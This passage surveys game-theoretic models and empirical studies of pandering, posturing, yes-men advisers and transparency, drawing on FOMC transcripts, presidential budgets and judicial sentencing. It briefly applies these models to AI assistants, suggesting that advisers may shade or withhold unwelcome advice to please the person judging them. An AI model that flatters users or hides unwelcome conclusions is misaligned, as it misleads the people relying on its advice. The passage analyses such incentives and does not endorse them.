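Officials may also wrongly defy the voters when neither outcome can become known. *Challenger entry and electoral accountability* (Morrier, 2025) changes one assumption of the 2001 model by giving less able officials no signal, so they know only what the voters know, which is that *a* is more likely to be right. If they were honest, they would always choose *a*, and only able officials would ever choose *b*.

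Whether defiance looks clever or foolish therefore depends on how good the less able officials' information is. With *p* still at 0.7, if their signals are right 71% of the time, honest ones choose *b* about 42% of the time. That is more often than able officials do, so choosing *b* suggests that an official is less able. If their signals are right 69% of the time, *a* is still slightly more likely to be right even after a signal for *b*. Honest ones then never choose *b*, and choosing it would prove that an official is able. Voters would need to know quite precisely how accurate the less able officials' signals are to know which inference to draw.

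In Morrier's model, less able officials exploit this inference by choosing *b* to look as if they know something. He calls this posturing, a word that other writers use for actions meant to show good motives. It is also fake leadership, since everything the official knows favours *a*. With half of officials able and a challenger at 0.50, less able officials posture 30% of the time if they value re-election enough. They are then right in 58% of their decisions, instead of the 70% they would get by following public opinion. This loss of 12 percentage points compares with about two from pandering in the earlier example.

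In this equilibrium, half of the officials who make the unpopular choice have no information in favour of it. Contradicting the public is therefore not in itself a sign of honesty. It isn't a sign of ability either, because an official who chose *b* is just as likely to be able as one who chose *a*.

Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, find a similar pretence in the decision to act at all. In their model, an able politician may develop a good policy early in his term, late in it or never. A less able one never does, but he can enact a bad policy and ask voters to be patient. Voters see when a politician acted and whether his policy has shown results. A good policy may not show results before the election, so a less able politician can pass for an able one who was unlucky.

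Suppose that half of politicians are able, and that all politicians gain only reputation from enacting a policy. Each half-term, an able politician who doesn't yet have a good policy has an even chance of finding one, and a good policy already in force has an even chance of showing success. With these numbers, less able politicians in the model enact a bad policy early a quarter of the time and late a quarter of the time, and otherwise do nothing. Two thirds of early policies are good, but only half of late ones are. Voters in this model therefore have reason to be more suspicious of a bold policy enacted shortly before an election.

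### Challengers who can stay out

In the 2001 model, the challenger always runs. Real challengers often stay out of races they expect to lose, and in Morrier's model the challenger runs only if his chance of winning is high enough to justify the cost of a campaign. If he doesn't run, the incumbent automatically stays in office. Voters don't learn the policy's outcome before the election, but they may learn directly whether the incumbent is able.

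An official can gain more from posturing when it keeps a challenger from running than when it only helps him beat one. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and β is 0.9. A less able official will posture only if it raises his chance of keeping office by more than 0.63. If the challenger always runs and there is an even chance that voters will find the official out, posturing can raise that chance by at most 0.5, so he chooses *a*. Now suppose the challenger runs only if he has at least a 40% chance of winning. An incumbent who seems able enough then faces no opponent, so it no longer matters whether voters would have found him out. Posturing can now raise his chance of keeping office from 0 to 1, which is more than the 0.63 he needs, so he has a reason to posture.

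High campaign costs can also stop posturing. Suppose voters have a 30% chance of finding the incumbent out, and the challenger's reputation is 0.50. If the challenger always runs, less able officials posture 30% of the time. If the challenger runs only when he has at least a 90% chance of winning, he stays out even against an official who chose *a*, because his chance of winning is then 88%. The incumbent gains nothing by looking clever, so he does the popular thing, which is also the right thing for an official without a signal.

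Without competition, voters can no longer replace an incumbent they find to be less able. With these numbers, they gain on average 0.06 right decisions in the first term and lose about 0.02 in the second. Morrier concludes that making it harder to run for office can sometimes leave voters better off. If the less able officials had useful signals of their own, as they do in the 2001 model, freeing them from competition would instead let them defy the public whenever those signals gave them reason to.

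## Does letting the principal see more make the agent more candid?

In the models so far, voters always see what an official did, but they may or may not learn how it turned out. If they are likely enough to learn the outcome, he usually has less reason to pander. Giving them a clearer view of his actions can give him more reason to pander, because he may then choose whatever voters expect a good official to choose.

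### Judging by results alone

Suppose a fund manager chooses each year between technology shares and government bonds. Technology does better in half of all years. Half of managers are able, meaning they always recognise a technology year but can only guess in a bond year. The rest guess every time. No manager knows which kind he is, and each wants investors to think he is able.

In an example from *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005), a manager follows his own analysis if investors see only whether he picked the better investment, and he is right five years in eight. A success raises the chance that he is able from one half to three fifths, and a failure lowers it to one third, so he protects his reputation by trying to be right.

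Honesty breaks down if investors can see the portfolio as well. If managers were honest, able ones would pick technology in three quarters of years and the others in only half, so picking technology would be a sign of ability. In a technology year, a manager who picked it would be able with probability two thirds, and one who picked bonds would certainly not be. In a bond year, investors would learn nothing from either choice. Picking technology could therefore never hurt a manager's reputation and might help it, so he would pick it even when his analysis favoured bonds. All managers end up picking technology whatever their analysis indicates. They are right half the time, and investors can't tell which of them are able.

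Both kinds of year are equally likely here, so technology isn't the popular choice. But if able managers were equally good at recognising both kinds, whichever choice was more likely to be right beforehand would suggest ability, and a manager who conformed by making that choice would be pandering.

Seeing the portfolio would help investors if able managers could recognise at least three quarters of bond years. Picking bonds would then no longer look bad enough to deter an honest manager, and investors could judge his ability better by seeing what he picked. But they always want to look once he has chosen, and Prat points out that they would learn the most from looking in the cases where they should have promised not to.

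Prat also shows that a principal can safely see more of the action when she sees outcomes more reliably. In the original example, if investors always see a manager's results, he stays honest as long as they have no more than a 29% chance of seeing his portfolio. If they see his results only half the time, the limit falls to 15%. This is an argument for keeping a decision private until its consequences are known. Prat cites Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law but doesn't entitle citizens to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

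He also cites a comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, in which the shares held by American pension funds did worse than those held by mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies directly to professional investors, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The worse performance of pension funds fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

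Advice is hard to hide because the person advised has to hear it. Someone else could still judge the adviser by results alone, and in principle the people who rate an AI's answers could too.

### When voters doubt the official's motives

Prat's agent wants to look able. Fox (2007), in *Government transparency and policymaking*, reaches a similar conclusion about a lawmaker whom voters suspect of being an ideologue. If the lawmaker expects voters to see his choice and cares enough about re-election, he picks the policy that makes him look unbiased, even when another would be better for them. Some lawmakers would therefore choose the better policy only if voters couldn't see the choice.

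An official whose choices and results both stay hidden is in the same position as Maskin and Tirole's judge, because his choice can't affect whether he keeps his job. Secrecy is therefore better than pandering only when a judge would be too, which is when the official is more likely to share the public's preferences than the popular action is to be right.

### A critic who is sometimes wrong

Voters rarely see outcomes for themselves and often depend on journalists and other commentators, who make mistakes. Shotts told Snyder that an effective press generally makes pandering less likely. But he and Scott Ashworth show in *Does Informative Media Commentary Reduce Politicians' Incentives to Pander?* (2010) that an honest commentator can also make pandering worse.

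The cause is what they call an asymmetric burden of proof. Voters demand proof that a choice was right only when it was unpopular, so a mistaken critic is more dangerous to an official who made the unpopular choice.

The earlier example of officials who want to seem competent shows how this can create pandering where there was none. The popular action *a* is right 70% of the time, half of officials are able, and the rest have signals that are right 80% of the time. The challenger has a 40% chance of being able. Without commentary, voters keep the incumbent whichever action he chooses, so he follows his signal.

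A critic now reports whether the official's choice was right, and his reports are correct 70% of the time for either action. If he condemns an official who chose *a*, voters still think the official able with probability 0.50, because they had good reason to expect *a* to be right, so they keep the official. If he condemns an official who chose *b*, that probability falls to 0.35, and voters replace the official.

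A less able official whose signal favours *b* is 63% sure that *b* is right, but if he chooses it, there is a 45% chance that the critic will condemn it, often wrongly. If he doesn't discount the future, choosing *b* is worth 1.07 to him and choosing *a* is worth 1.17. In equilibrium he panders about 21% of the time when his signal favours *b*.

With these numbers, the critic does harm if his accuracy is between 60% and 89%. Below that range, voters ignore him. Above it, his criticism is convincing enough to bring down even an official who chose *a*. The popular choice no longer protects the official, so he goes back to following his signal.

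Ashworth and Shotts find that a "yes man", a commentator who criticises the incumbent only on overwhelming evidence, can sometimes do better. Suppose the commentator finds conclusive proof of half of all mistakes and otherwise praises whatever the official did. The official no longer has to fear a false alarm, and *b* is now worth 1.28 to him against 0.92 for *a*, so he follows his signal. Voters learn less about each decision because the commentator holds back his doubts, but in this example they get better decisions.

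### Voters who look only when it might change their vote

Accurate information has no effect if voters ignore it. In *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2022), a voter sees the official's choice and then decides whether to spend effort finding out if it was right. She can't commit in advance to checking, so she checks only when the answer might change her vote. She therefore looks for a failure if she would otherwise keep the official, and for a success if she would otherwise dismiss him.

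In the same example, with the challenger again at 0.40 but no critic, the voter means to keep the incumbent, so she would be looking for a failure. If officials follow their signals, 21% of those who chose *b* were wrong, compared with 5% of those who chose *a*. Finding a failure would lead her to elect the challenger, who is able with probability 0.40, and an able official makes 0.2 more right decisions in the next term than a less able one. Checking *b* is therefore worth 0.21 × 0.40 × 0.2, or about 0.016 of a right decision, while checking *a* is worth about 0.004.

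If checking costs 0.01, she checks *b* but not *a*. An incumbent who was safe with either action now has a reason to choose *a*, because she won't check it. The table shows how often less able officials pander when their signal favours *b*.

| Cost of checking | What the voter checks | Pandering, challenger at 0.40 | Pandering, challenger at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Both actions | 0% | 0% |
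| 0.01 | Always *b*, rarely or never *a* | 55% | 21% |
| 0.03 | Neither | 0% | 21% |

Even at the middle cost, the official who is ahead doesn't always pander. If he did, so many popular choices would be mistakes that the voter would start checking those too.

Lowering the cost of information can therefore leave voters worse off. When the incumbent is ahead and the cost falls from 0.03 to 0.01, less able officials are right about 75% of the time instead of 80%, and the voter gains almost nothing from choosing better officials. If the cost falls further, to 0.003, she checks everything and the pandering stops.

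Checking only one action can also reduce pandering. Suppose the race is close enough that, without checking, the voter would keep anyone who chose *a* and dismiss anyone who chose *b*. If she checks *b*, an official who chose it and was right now keeps his job. Devdariani and Hirsch describe him as "caught in the act of being good". If *P* is the probability he gives to *b* being right, he follows a signal for *b* when

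2*P* − 1 ≥ β*s*(1 − *P*).

Here β is the discount factor and *s* is the accuracy of his signals, so β*s* is what another term is worth to him. Without any checking, the right-hand side would be β*s*, so honesty would be harder to sustain. The condition above is the same if she checks only *a*, which exposes panderers who were wrong. In both cases, pandering helps him keep his job only when his signal for *b* was mistaken. Signals that are right 80% of the time narrowly fail the condition, which is why checking only *b* did harm in the example, but signals that are right 85% of the time meet it.

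Officials who are behind can pander for the opposite reason, to attract attention. A voter who plans to dismiss the incumbent is looking for a success, which she is more likely to find after the popular action, *a*. With the challenger at 0.54, however, she checks *a* alone only if the cost of checking is between about 0.0025 and 0.003. The unpopular action usually gets more scrutiny, partly because a failure proves that an official is less able, while a success is only weak evidence that he is able.

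The same reasoning explains why this kind of attention can't produce fake leadership. An official who is ahead wants to avoid scrutiny, which the unpopular action attracts, while one who is behind wants the scrutiny that the popular action attracts. In a close race, full checking of both actions would do the most to make the unpopular one attractive, but then he could keep his job only by being right, so he would do best to follow his signal. The mayor who dismantled a sound bridge had a reason to do so only because demolition exposes the steel whether or not voters are curious.

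Devdariani and Hirsch don't test any of this on real voters, but their model predicts that people will follow political news most closely in even races, and more closely after an unpopular decision than after a popular one.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on what happens when outsiders can see more of an agent's conduct comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to all future meetings.

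Outsiders could already see how the economy was doing and how members formally voted. With the change, they would eventually be able to read what each member had argued. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publishing such records would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said before and after the discovery in 72 meetings held under Greenspan between 1989 and 1997. They looked at spoken disagreement with his proposals because formal votes were almost always close to unanimous. Members became less likely to voice dissent once they knew the public would read it. In the 2004 working paper version, Meade and Stasavage report this for opinions on both the current interest rate and which way policy should lean next.

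Comparing meetings before and after publication began can't show that publication caused the difference, because the economy also changed over those years and members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, therefore compared how newcomers and long-serving members changed. Newcomers to the Federal Reserve have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. A change that affected everyone equally, such as a recession, would not affect this comparison.

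They followed the 19 members who were serving in late 1993, from four years before the change to four years after, and used software to count words and identify topics. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their prepared reading of the economy. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates. The table gives the extra change among newcomers, compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

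| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy, but a narrower range when discussing interest rates, where they used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers prepare more thoroughly, which economists call a discipline effect, and made them more reluctant to stand out. To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Newcomers became more influential, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

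These measures are indirect. A member can cite more figures without understanding the economy any better, and colleagues may take up a topic for reasons other than its value. Some disagreement may also have moved out of the recorded meeting. Greenspan used to visit governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. But private talks probably don't explain the whole pattern, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results among the regional presidents alone, who worked outside Washington and had less opportunity for such talks.

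The five-year delay makes the conformity more striking. Readers of the transcripts would already know how the economy had turned out, which is the order of disclosure that Prat's theory favours. But members were conforming to Greenspan and their colleagues rather than to public opinion, so their behaviour closely resembles pandering without being a direct case of it.

A fall in dissent also doesn't prove that decisions got worse, because some of the lost dissent may have reflected bias. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman 29% of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about ten percentage points among governors and about four among regional presidents.

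They then estimated a model of how members weigh information, policy preferences and reputation. In the model, publication lowers the chance that a member recommends the right policy in booms but raises it overall, mainly because members who habitually favour high or low interest rates hide the habit to look competent and unbiased. Maskin and Tirole expected elections to discipline badly motivated officials in the same way. The estimate depends heavily on the model, however, because the researchers had to use the members' own behaviour to infer which recommendations were right.

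## Why do advisers withhold unwelcome advice?

The officials in the earlier models carried out their own decisions, but an AI assistant usually only advises, and the user decides. Advice has no effect unless the principal believes it, so an adviser has to consider what she will infer from it about the question and about him. This can give even an adviser who shares her aims reasons to withhold an unwelcome conclusion.

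### Guessing what the boss thinks

Suppose a manager pays an analyst to estimate the sales of a new product. Nobody will know the true figure for years, so she judges his estimate by how close it is to her own impression. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this gives the analyst a reason to report what he thinks she already believes. He has this reason even if she doesn't enjoy flattery, because she wants to reward his effort and can measure it only by her own impression.

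Suppose the analyst's research points to sales of 100,000, and he has heard that the manager expects about 140,000. He would help her most by reporting his own finding, which she can combine with what she already thinks. But if his research, her impression and his idea of her impression are all equally error-prone, his best guess at her impression is about 127,000, and reporting that figure is most likely to earn him a bonus.

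The manager may know that he does this, but she can only partly correct for it. She can subtract the effect of her own impression, but she can't tell how far he misjudged it, so his mistake stays in the report. The shaded report reduces her expected squared error by only a sixth, while his honest finding would have halved it.

Stronger incentives make this worse. Suppose the analyst loses pay in proportion to the squared distance between his report and her impression. He also dislikes misreporting, in proportion to the squared distance between his report and what he found.

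| Weight on pay, relative to dislike of misreporting | His report | Her squared error, compared with having no analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 113,000 | 56% |
| 3 | 120,000 | 67% |
| Very large | 127,000 | 83% |

The top row assumes that the analyst would do the research without a bonus. If he wouldn't, the manager has to choose between an honest analyst who has done no work and a diligent one who shades his findings. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to get honesty, and that the desire to conform is likely to make firms centralise decisions.

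Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get an adviser both to work hard and to report truthfully. In the example, the manager could ask the analyst for two numbers, his finding and his guess at her impression, and pay him according to how well a fixed formula combining them predicts what she thinks. He would gain nothing by misreporting either number, and better research would still earn him more. But to write the formula, she would have to know in advance how accurate his research and his guesses are.

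### Hiding the principal's opinion

It is simpler for the manager to keep her impression to herself. If the analyst has no hint of it, his best guess at what she thinks is his own finding, so the same bonus now rewards him for reporting the 100,000 he found. A chatbot user can do something similar by asking whether a business plan is sound without saying it is his.

A manager who keeps her opinion from a worker may deprive him of information he could use. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager who decides whether to tell a worker what she knows before he starts his research. The worker benefits only if her final estimate is close to the truth, so he has no reason to flatter her. This allows the model to isolate the effect of secrecy on his effort.

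If an adviser tells her principal what she knows, he can search in the right places and avoid rediscovering it. But his own research then matters less to the result, so he may do less of it. She gains from hiding what she knows only if it wouldn't have made his research much easier.

Secrecy can also hurt the manager. A worker who hears nothing can't tell whether she is uninformed or keeping quiet, and he works less hard in case she already knows the answer. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find that she would do better to commit in advance to sharing more often than she otherwise would. Some firms do this by opening their accounts to all employees.

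A manager who worries about both flattery and wasted effort could share her evidence and withhold her conclusion. This works only if her advisers can't infer the conclusion from the evidence, which they often can if she has picked out the facts that impressed her.

### Advice that sounds biased

An adviser may also hide the truth from a principal who has no opinion of her own. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) mentions a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

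Suppose a policymaker has to choose between isolating Cuba (*A*) and improving relations (*B*), and thinks each is equally likely to be right. She also believes that 70% of analysts share her aims and report honestly, while the other 30% recommend *B* whatever they find. Honest analysts therefore recommend *B* half the time. If an analyst recommends *B*, her trust in him (the probability she assigns to his being honest) falls from 0.70 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, whereas it rises to 1 if he recommends *A*.

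Learning the outcome doesn't fully restore her trust in the analyst. If an honest analyst's findings are right 80% of the time, her trust recovers to 0.65 when *B* proves right and drops to 0.32 when it proves wrong. Even an analyst whose unwelcome advice was right is trusted less than before he spoke, because a biased analyst would certainly have said *B*, while an honest one might have missed it.

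In Maskin and Tirole's model, being proved right protects an official's reputation, because badly motivated officials always want the wrong action. Morris's biased adviser wants one particular action, which is sometimes right, so being proved right doesn't show that an adviser who recommended it is unbiased.

An honest analyst who wants only good policy may still care about this loss of trust, because he wants the policymaker to believe him next time. Suppose there will be one more decision, and both want to minimise the squared distance between her policy and the ideal one. With the numbers above, an honest analyst who has found that *B* is right will say *A* only if the next decision matters about 22 times as much as this one. Few single decisions matter that much more than the last. But Morris's analysis of the first decision applies whatever the adviser's reason for wanting trust, and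 an analyst who could lose his career over a suspicion has much more at stake than his influence on one later policy.

If reputation matters enough, both kinds of analyst end up giving advice unrelated to the facts, and the policymaker learns nothing. The more often honest analysts say *A* regardless of what they have found, the less she changes her policy when she hears it. Lying then does less immediate harm, so they are more tempted to do it. Saying *B* now looks even more suspicious, and she hardly believes it anyway, so biased analysts lose their reason to say it. Morris's proof of this result covers only cases where the present decision is minor compared with later ones, which is also when bad advice does the least harm.

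The result depends on the policymaker knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If a biased adviser were equally likely to favour either policy, neither recommendation would be more suspicious than the other, and honest analysts could tell the truth. But with more than two options, advice would tend to cluster in the middle. Honesty is also easier to sustain if the adviser can prove what he found, or if he dislikes lying for its own sake. That dislike gives him a reason to tell the truth even when nobody believes him, which an adviser who cares only about policy would not have.

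The policymaker could remove the temptation by ignoring an analyst's past advice, for example by leaving the next decision to a colleague who hasn't heard it. But biased advisers would then no longer give honest advice to build trust, an effect Morris calls discipline, and she would never find out who they were, which he calls sorting. In the example, sorting helps her little as long as she has to keep the same analyst. When honest analysts tell the truth, remembering what they said reduces her expected squared error on the next decision by about 3%. Sorting would help more if she could replace an analyst she had come to distrust.

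She could instead pay for advice that turns out to be right. Morris says she would generally want to do this if she could commit to it, but he points out that political advisers, journal referees and others rarely work on such terms.

### Revealing the direction but not the strength

Now suppose the principal trusts an adviser's motives and wants to know only how competent he is. She always learns the outcome and compares it with his advice. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) find that even this adviser usually can't reveal everything he knows.

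On a yes-or-no question, the adviser can be honest if the principal's initial belief isn't too strong. If advisers' evidence is right 80% of the time on average, they report it truthfully as long as she thinks the popular answer is no more than 80% likely. If she is more confident than that, an adviser with contrary evidence is still more likely to look right by giving the popular answer. Every adviser therefore gives it, and she learns nothing. If she started at 85%, hearing one adviser's contrary evidence would have lowered her belief to 59%, which might have persuaded her to get a second opinion before acting.

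When the answer is a number, experts have reason to misreport in a wider range of cases. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by about 2%, and an expert's analysis points to 4%. He knows his analysis is fallible, so he also takes the usual rate into account and expects 3%. If the principal treats his report as the raw result of his analysis, and will judge his skill by how close it comes to actual growth, the expert does best to say 3% rather than 4%.

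She could learn to read a report of 3% as a result of 4%. But then he would report 2.5% so that she read it as 3%, and he would have a reason to shade again whatever other method she used to work out his exact result. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible except in special cases, such as when nobody has any idea of the answer beforehand.

The expert can still credibly tell her whether his result was above or below 2%. If growth and the error in his analysis both have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a fully honest report would halve her expected squared error, while knowing only the direction would reduce it by about a third.

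If the expert values his reputation in proportion to how able his evaluator thinks he is, he gains nothing on average from this loss of detail, because she knows that experts shade their reports. Future employers lose too, because they find it harder to tell which experts are good.

Consulting more experts doesn't help either if each has independent evidence and reports separately, because each has the same incentive as before. If they speak one after another, they may also copy each other. *Information aggregation in debate* (2001) models committee members who may suppress their own evidence because they want to appear well informed. The chair can draw out more of the evidence by choosing who speaks first, but never all of it, and the common practice of hearing the least expert members first isn't always best. A committee with more able members can reach worse decisions because they are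 more inclined to follow each other.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a suitable schedule of payments would offset an expert's temptation to shade his forecast, and that the schedule might cost less if payment also depended on the outcome. For example, if the expert's fee fell with the square of his forecast error and he had no wider reputation to protect, he would say 3%, and the principal could work back to 4%. Judging an adviser by results therefore works better when the principal uses them to set his fee than when she uses them to estimate his talent. But an expert who hopes to find other clients will still care what they think of him.

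### News that fits what readers believe

Readers often have no way to check a news story, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its stories seem plausible. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model of media reputation, this can lead outlets to slant the news towards what their readers already believe.

Readers judge news outlets by the same inference that voters used to judge officials' ability. If outlets report honestly, a reader who expects *A* to be true will think an outlet more reliable after it reports *A* than after it reports *B*. A reader who expects *B* will conclude the opposite. Outlets with different audiences therefore have reason to slant in different directions, and each can seem more reliable than the others to its own readers.

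If the truth sometimes comes out afterwards, and an outlet's income rises in proportion to its readers' trust, a less reliable outlet with evidence for *B* risks losing all credibility by reporting *A*. With the same numbers as in the officials' example, it does better to report *B* when the chance that readers learn the truth is above about 38%. Slant should therefore be weaker in stories about next week's election result than in those about whether a distant war was justified.

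In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) estimated the slant that would maximise each American daily newspaper's profits and compared it with the slant of what the paper printed. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner for far less. Newspapers clearly respond to what readers want, but the same pattern would appear if readers simply enjoyed having their opinions confirmed and never used a story to judge a newspaper's quality.

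### Contradicting in order to stand out

Some experts contradict the consensus too much. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) finds that managers who don't know how able they are follow the consensus, while those who know enough about their own ability go against it more than they should.

Suppose two people forecast economic growth, which is usually 2%. The errors in the able forecaster's analysis have a standard deviation of half a point, and the less able forecaster's have a standard deviation of one point. Both know how good they are, so the able one relies more on his own analysis, and his forecasts are usually further from 2%. Before anyone knows the outcome, an honest forecast of 4% is about 3.5 times as likely to come from the able forecaster as from the less able one. So a less able forecaster who expects 3% is tempted to give a higher number to seem able.

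Ottaviani and Sørensen find this kind of exaggeration when the principal treats the report as the expert's considered forecast. If she treats it as the raw result of the expert's analysis, experts who know their own ability still shade the report towards what she expects, though abler experts shade it less.

People who receive advice can have the same urge to stand out. A chief executive who overrules a consultant seems to know something the consultant doesn't, whereas following the recommendation shows only that she can listen. *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000) finds that decision-makers who care about their reputations may overrule advisers too often, and that some don't consult them at all, even when advice is free. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, which develops the same argument, finds that these decision-makers also contradict what everyone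 already believes.

An adviser who cares only about the outcome has a reason to misreport if he expects the chief executive to react against whatever he recommends. He may shade his advice to offset her reaction, withholding the truth because she is too eager to disagree with him.

The board could choose not to see the consultant's recommendation, so that the chief executive couldn't impress it by overruling the consultant. But then the board wouldn't know when she had ignored good advice. Judging her by results would avoid that problem, provided the results arrived before the board had to decide whether to keep her.

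*Do forecasters really care about consensus?* reports that firms in an Israeli survey, which controlled what they were told about other forecasts, showed a significant tendency to move their inflation forecasts away from the consensus. The strength of this tendency varied with the rate of inflation. However, firms answering a survey have less reason than professional forecasters to try to look skilled, so that motive may not explain the result.

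### Advice the principal may reject

An adviser who doesn't care about his reputation can still pander because he wants the principal to act. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an agent recommends one of several projects, and the principal can accept it or do something else entirely. They agree about the projects' merits, but the agent gives no weight to what she could gain by rejecting them all.

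An engineer advising a city on flood defences might know that a wetland would work slightly better than a wall, but expect the council to find a recommendation for the wetland less convincing than one for the wall and spend the money on roads instead. He would then recommend the wall, even though he and the council would both be better off with the wetland. Che and colleagues find that advisers behave this way when the principal's alternative, here the roads, is moderately attractive. The council could prevent this by promising to build whatever the engineer recommended, but it would then sometimes build flood defences when roads would have been better.

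A principal who fears hearing only what she already thinks might look for an adviser who disagrees with her. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who shares her goals but starts with a different belief about the facts. He works harder to gather evidence than one who agrees with her, partly because he expects the evidence to persuade her and partly because she may suspect him of hiding something if he comes back with nothing. But he is also more selective about what he shows her, so she has to weigh the extra evidence he would find against the extra he would withhold.

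## When do real officials defy public opinion?

Researchers who study real officials can't control what those officials know, as they can in a model of pandering. A governor who does what the public wants may believe it is right, may have talked the public into wanting it, or may have learned from the same events that changed the public's mind. Researchers can't distinguish any of these from pandering just by showing that opinion and policy moved together.

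### Comparing an official with himself

Most of the convincing studies compare the decisions an official makes when an election is near with those he makes when it is far off. The law sets election dates years ahead, so his incentives change on a fixed schedule, while his beliefs about crime or trade are unlikely to. If he decides similar cases differently as the election approaches, and stops doing so once he has no election to face, then agreement, persuasion and learning are all poor explanations. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, reviewing research on how states choose judges, points to trial court studies that rely on random case assignment and differences in electoral pressure within a state. Random assignment gives judges who are close to an election much the same mixture of cases as those who aren't.

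This method shows that the wish to keep the job changed the decision, but not which decision was better. An official who changes course before an election may be giving up his better judgement, or he may have been pleasing himself until the election disciplined him. To establish pandering, a researcher also has to show that informed voters would have preferred the official's earlier decisions, and few studies have evidence on that.

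It can be unclear whose approval an official is seeking. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page argued that American policy follows the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, and that average citizens have almost no independent influence. The political scientist Peter Enns disputes this in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), an exchange on a statistics blog. He thinks the data can't support such a strong conclusion, while the other participant suggests that people have always taken such claims as relative. When rich and middle-income voters want the same thing, a politician who serves either group serves both, so only the issues that divide them can show which group the politician is serving.

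### Presidents and their budgets

Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested their ideas on presidents in 2004, three years after they and Herron published the competence model. They compared presidents' proposals with what the public wanted on 235 budget issues from 1972 to 1999, all on which pollsters had regularly asked the public about spending. According to Newswise, the proposals matched public opinion 51% of the time.

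Agreement between presidents and the public was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32% on defence spending and foreign aid. Shotts and others call the first group "doorstep issues", because voters encounter them in daily life. Presidents may follow opinion on these issues because voters are watching. But voters also know more about these issues, so even a president who never pandered would agree with the public more often on them.

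The 32% is harder to fit into Maskin and Tirole's model, in which an informed president who shares the public's goals would take the popular side more than half the time. Either the public was usually mistaken about defence and foreign aid, or presidents wanted something that even a fully informed public would not have wanted.

The study's main result is that while the next election was distant, the president's approval rating had no bearing on whether he took the popular side. When the election was close, presidents below 50% became more likely to take the popular side as their approval rose, and those at 60% or more became less likely to, so presidents of middling popularity followed opinion most.

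The competence model predicts this, since its officials pander most when the race is even. The pattern also counts against persuasion as the main reason for agreement. Popular presidents should be the best at persuading the public, so agreement should keep rising with approval instead of falling.

Still, although there are 235 issues, the evidence on popularity before an election comes from only a handful of episodes. Six presidents held office in those years, sitting presidents fought only six re-election campaigns, and a president has the same approval rating for every item in a budget. A war or a recession can change a president's approval and his spending plans at the same time, and with so few campaigns, one or two such coincidences could affect the results.

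The study also cannot show whether unpopular presidents who defied the public were choosing the policies they believed in, as Shotts suggests, or engaging in fake leadership, because either would produce the same record.

### Trial judges before an election

Judges' sentences allow closer comparisons, because there are thousands of them and the crimes are similar. Pennsylvania trial judges serve ten-year terms and then face a retention election, a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Judges about to face the voters gave sentences about three to four months longer than judges at the start of a term, an increase of 24% to 37% on a median sentence of about a year.

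The lower figure comes from comparing each judge only with himself, so it can't be explained by harsher judges happening to be nearer their elections. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the electoral calendar.

Other things might change over a judge's term, though, such as lawyers' bargains or the policies of other elected officials. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, addressed these possibilities one at a time in Washington State, where judges face nonpartisan elections every four years. Sentences for serious violent crimes were 6.8 months, or about 10%, longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning. Much of the increase came from judges going above the range in the state's sentencing guidelines. They became three percentage points more likely to do so, from a base of about 6%.

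Their strongest evidence comes from the filing deadline. Challengers to a sitting judge had to register by the end of July for the November election, so a judge with no challenger by then was safe three months early. The governor and the state's attorney general ran in the same years but faced opponents until November. If those campaigns had caused the harsher sentences, unchallenged judges should have kept giving long sentences until November, but their sentences became shorter at the end of July.

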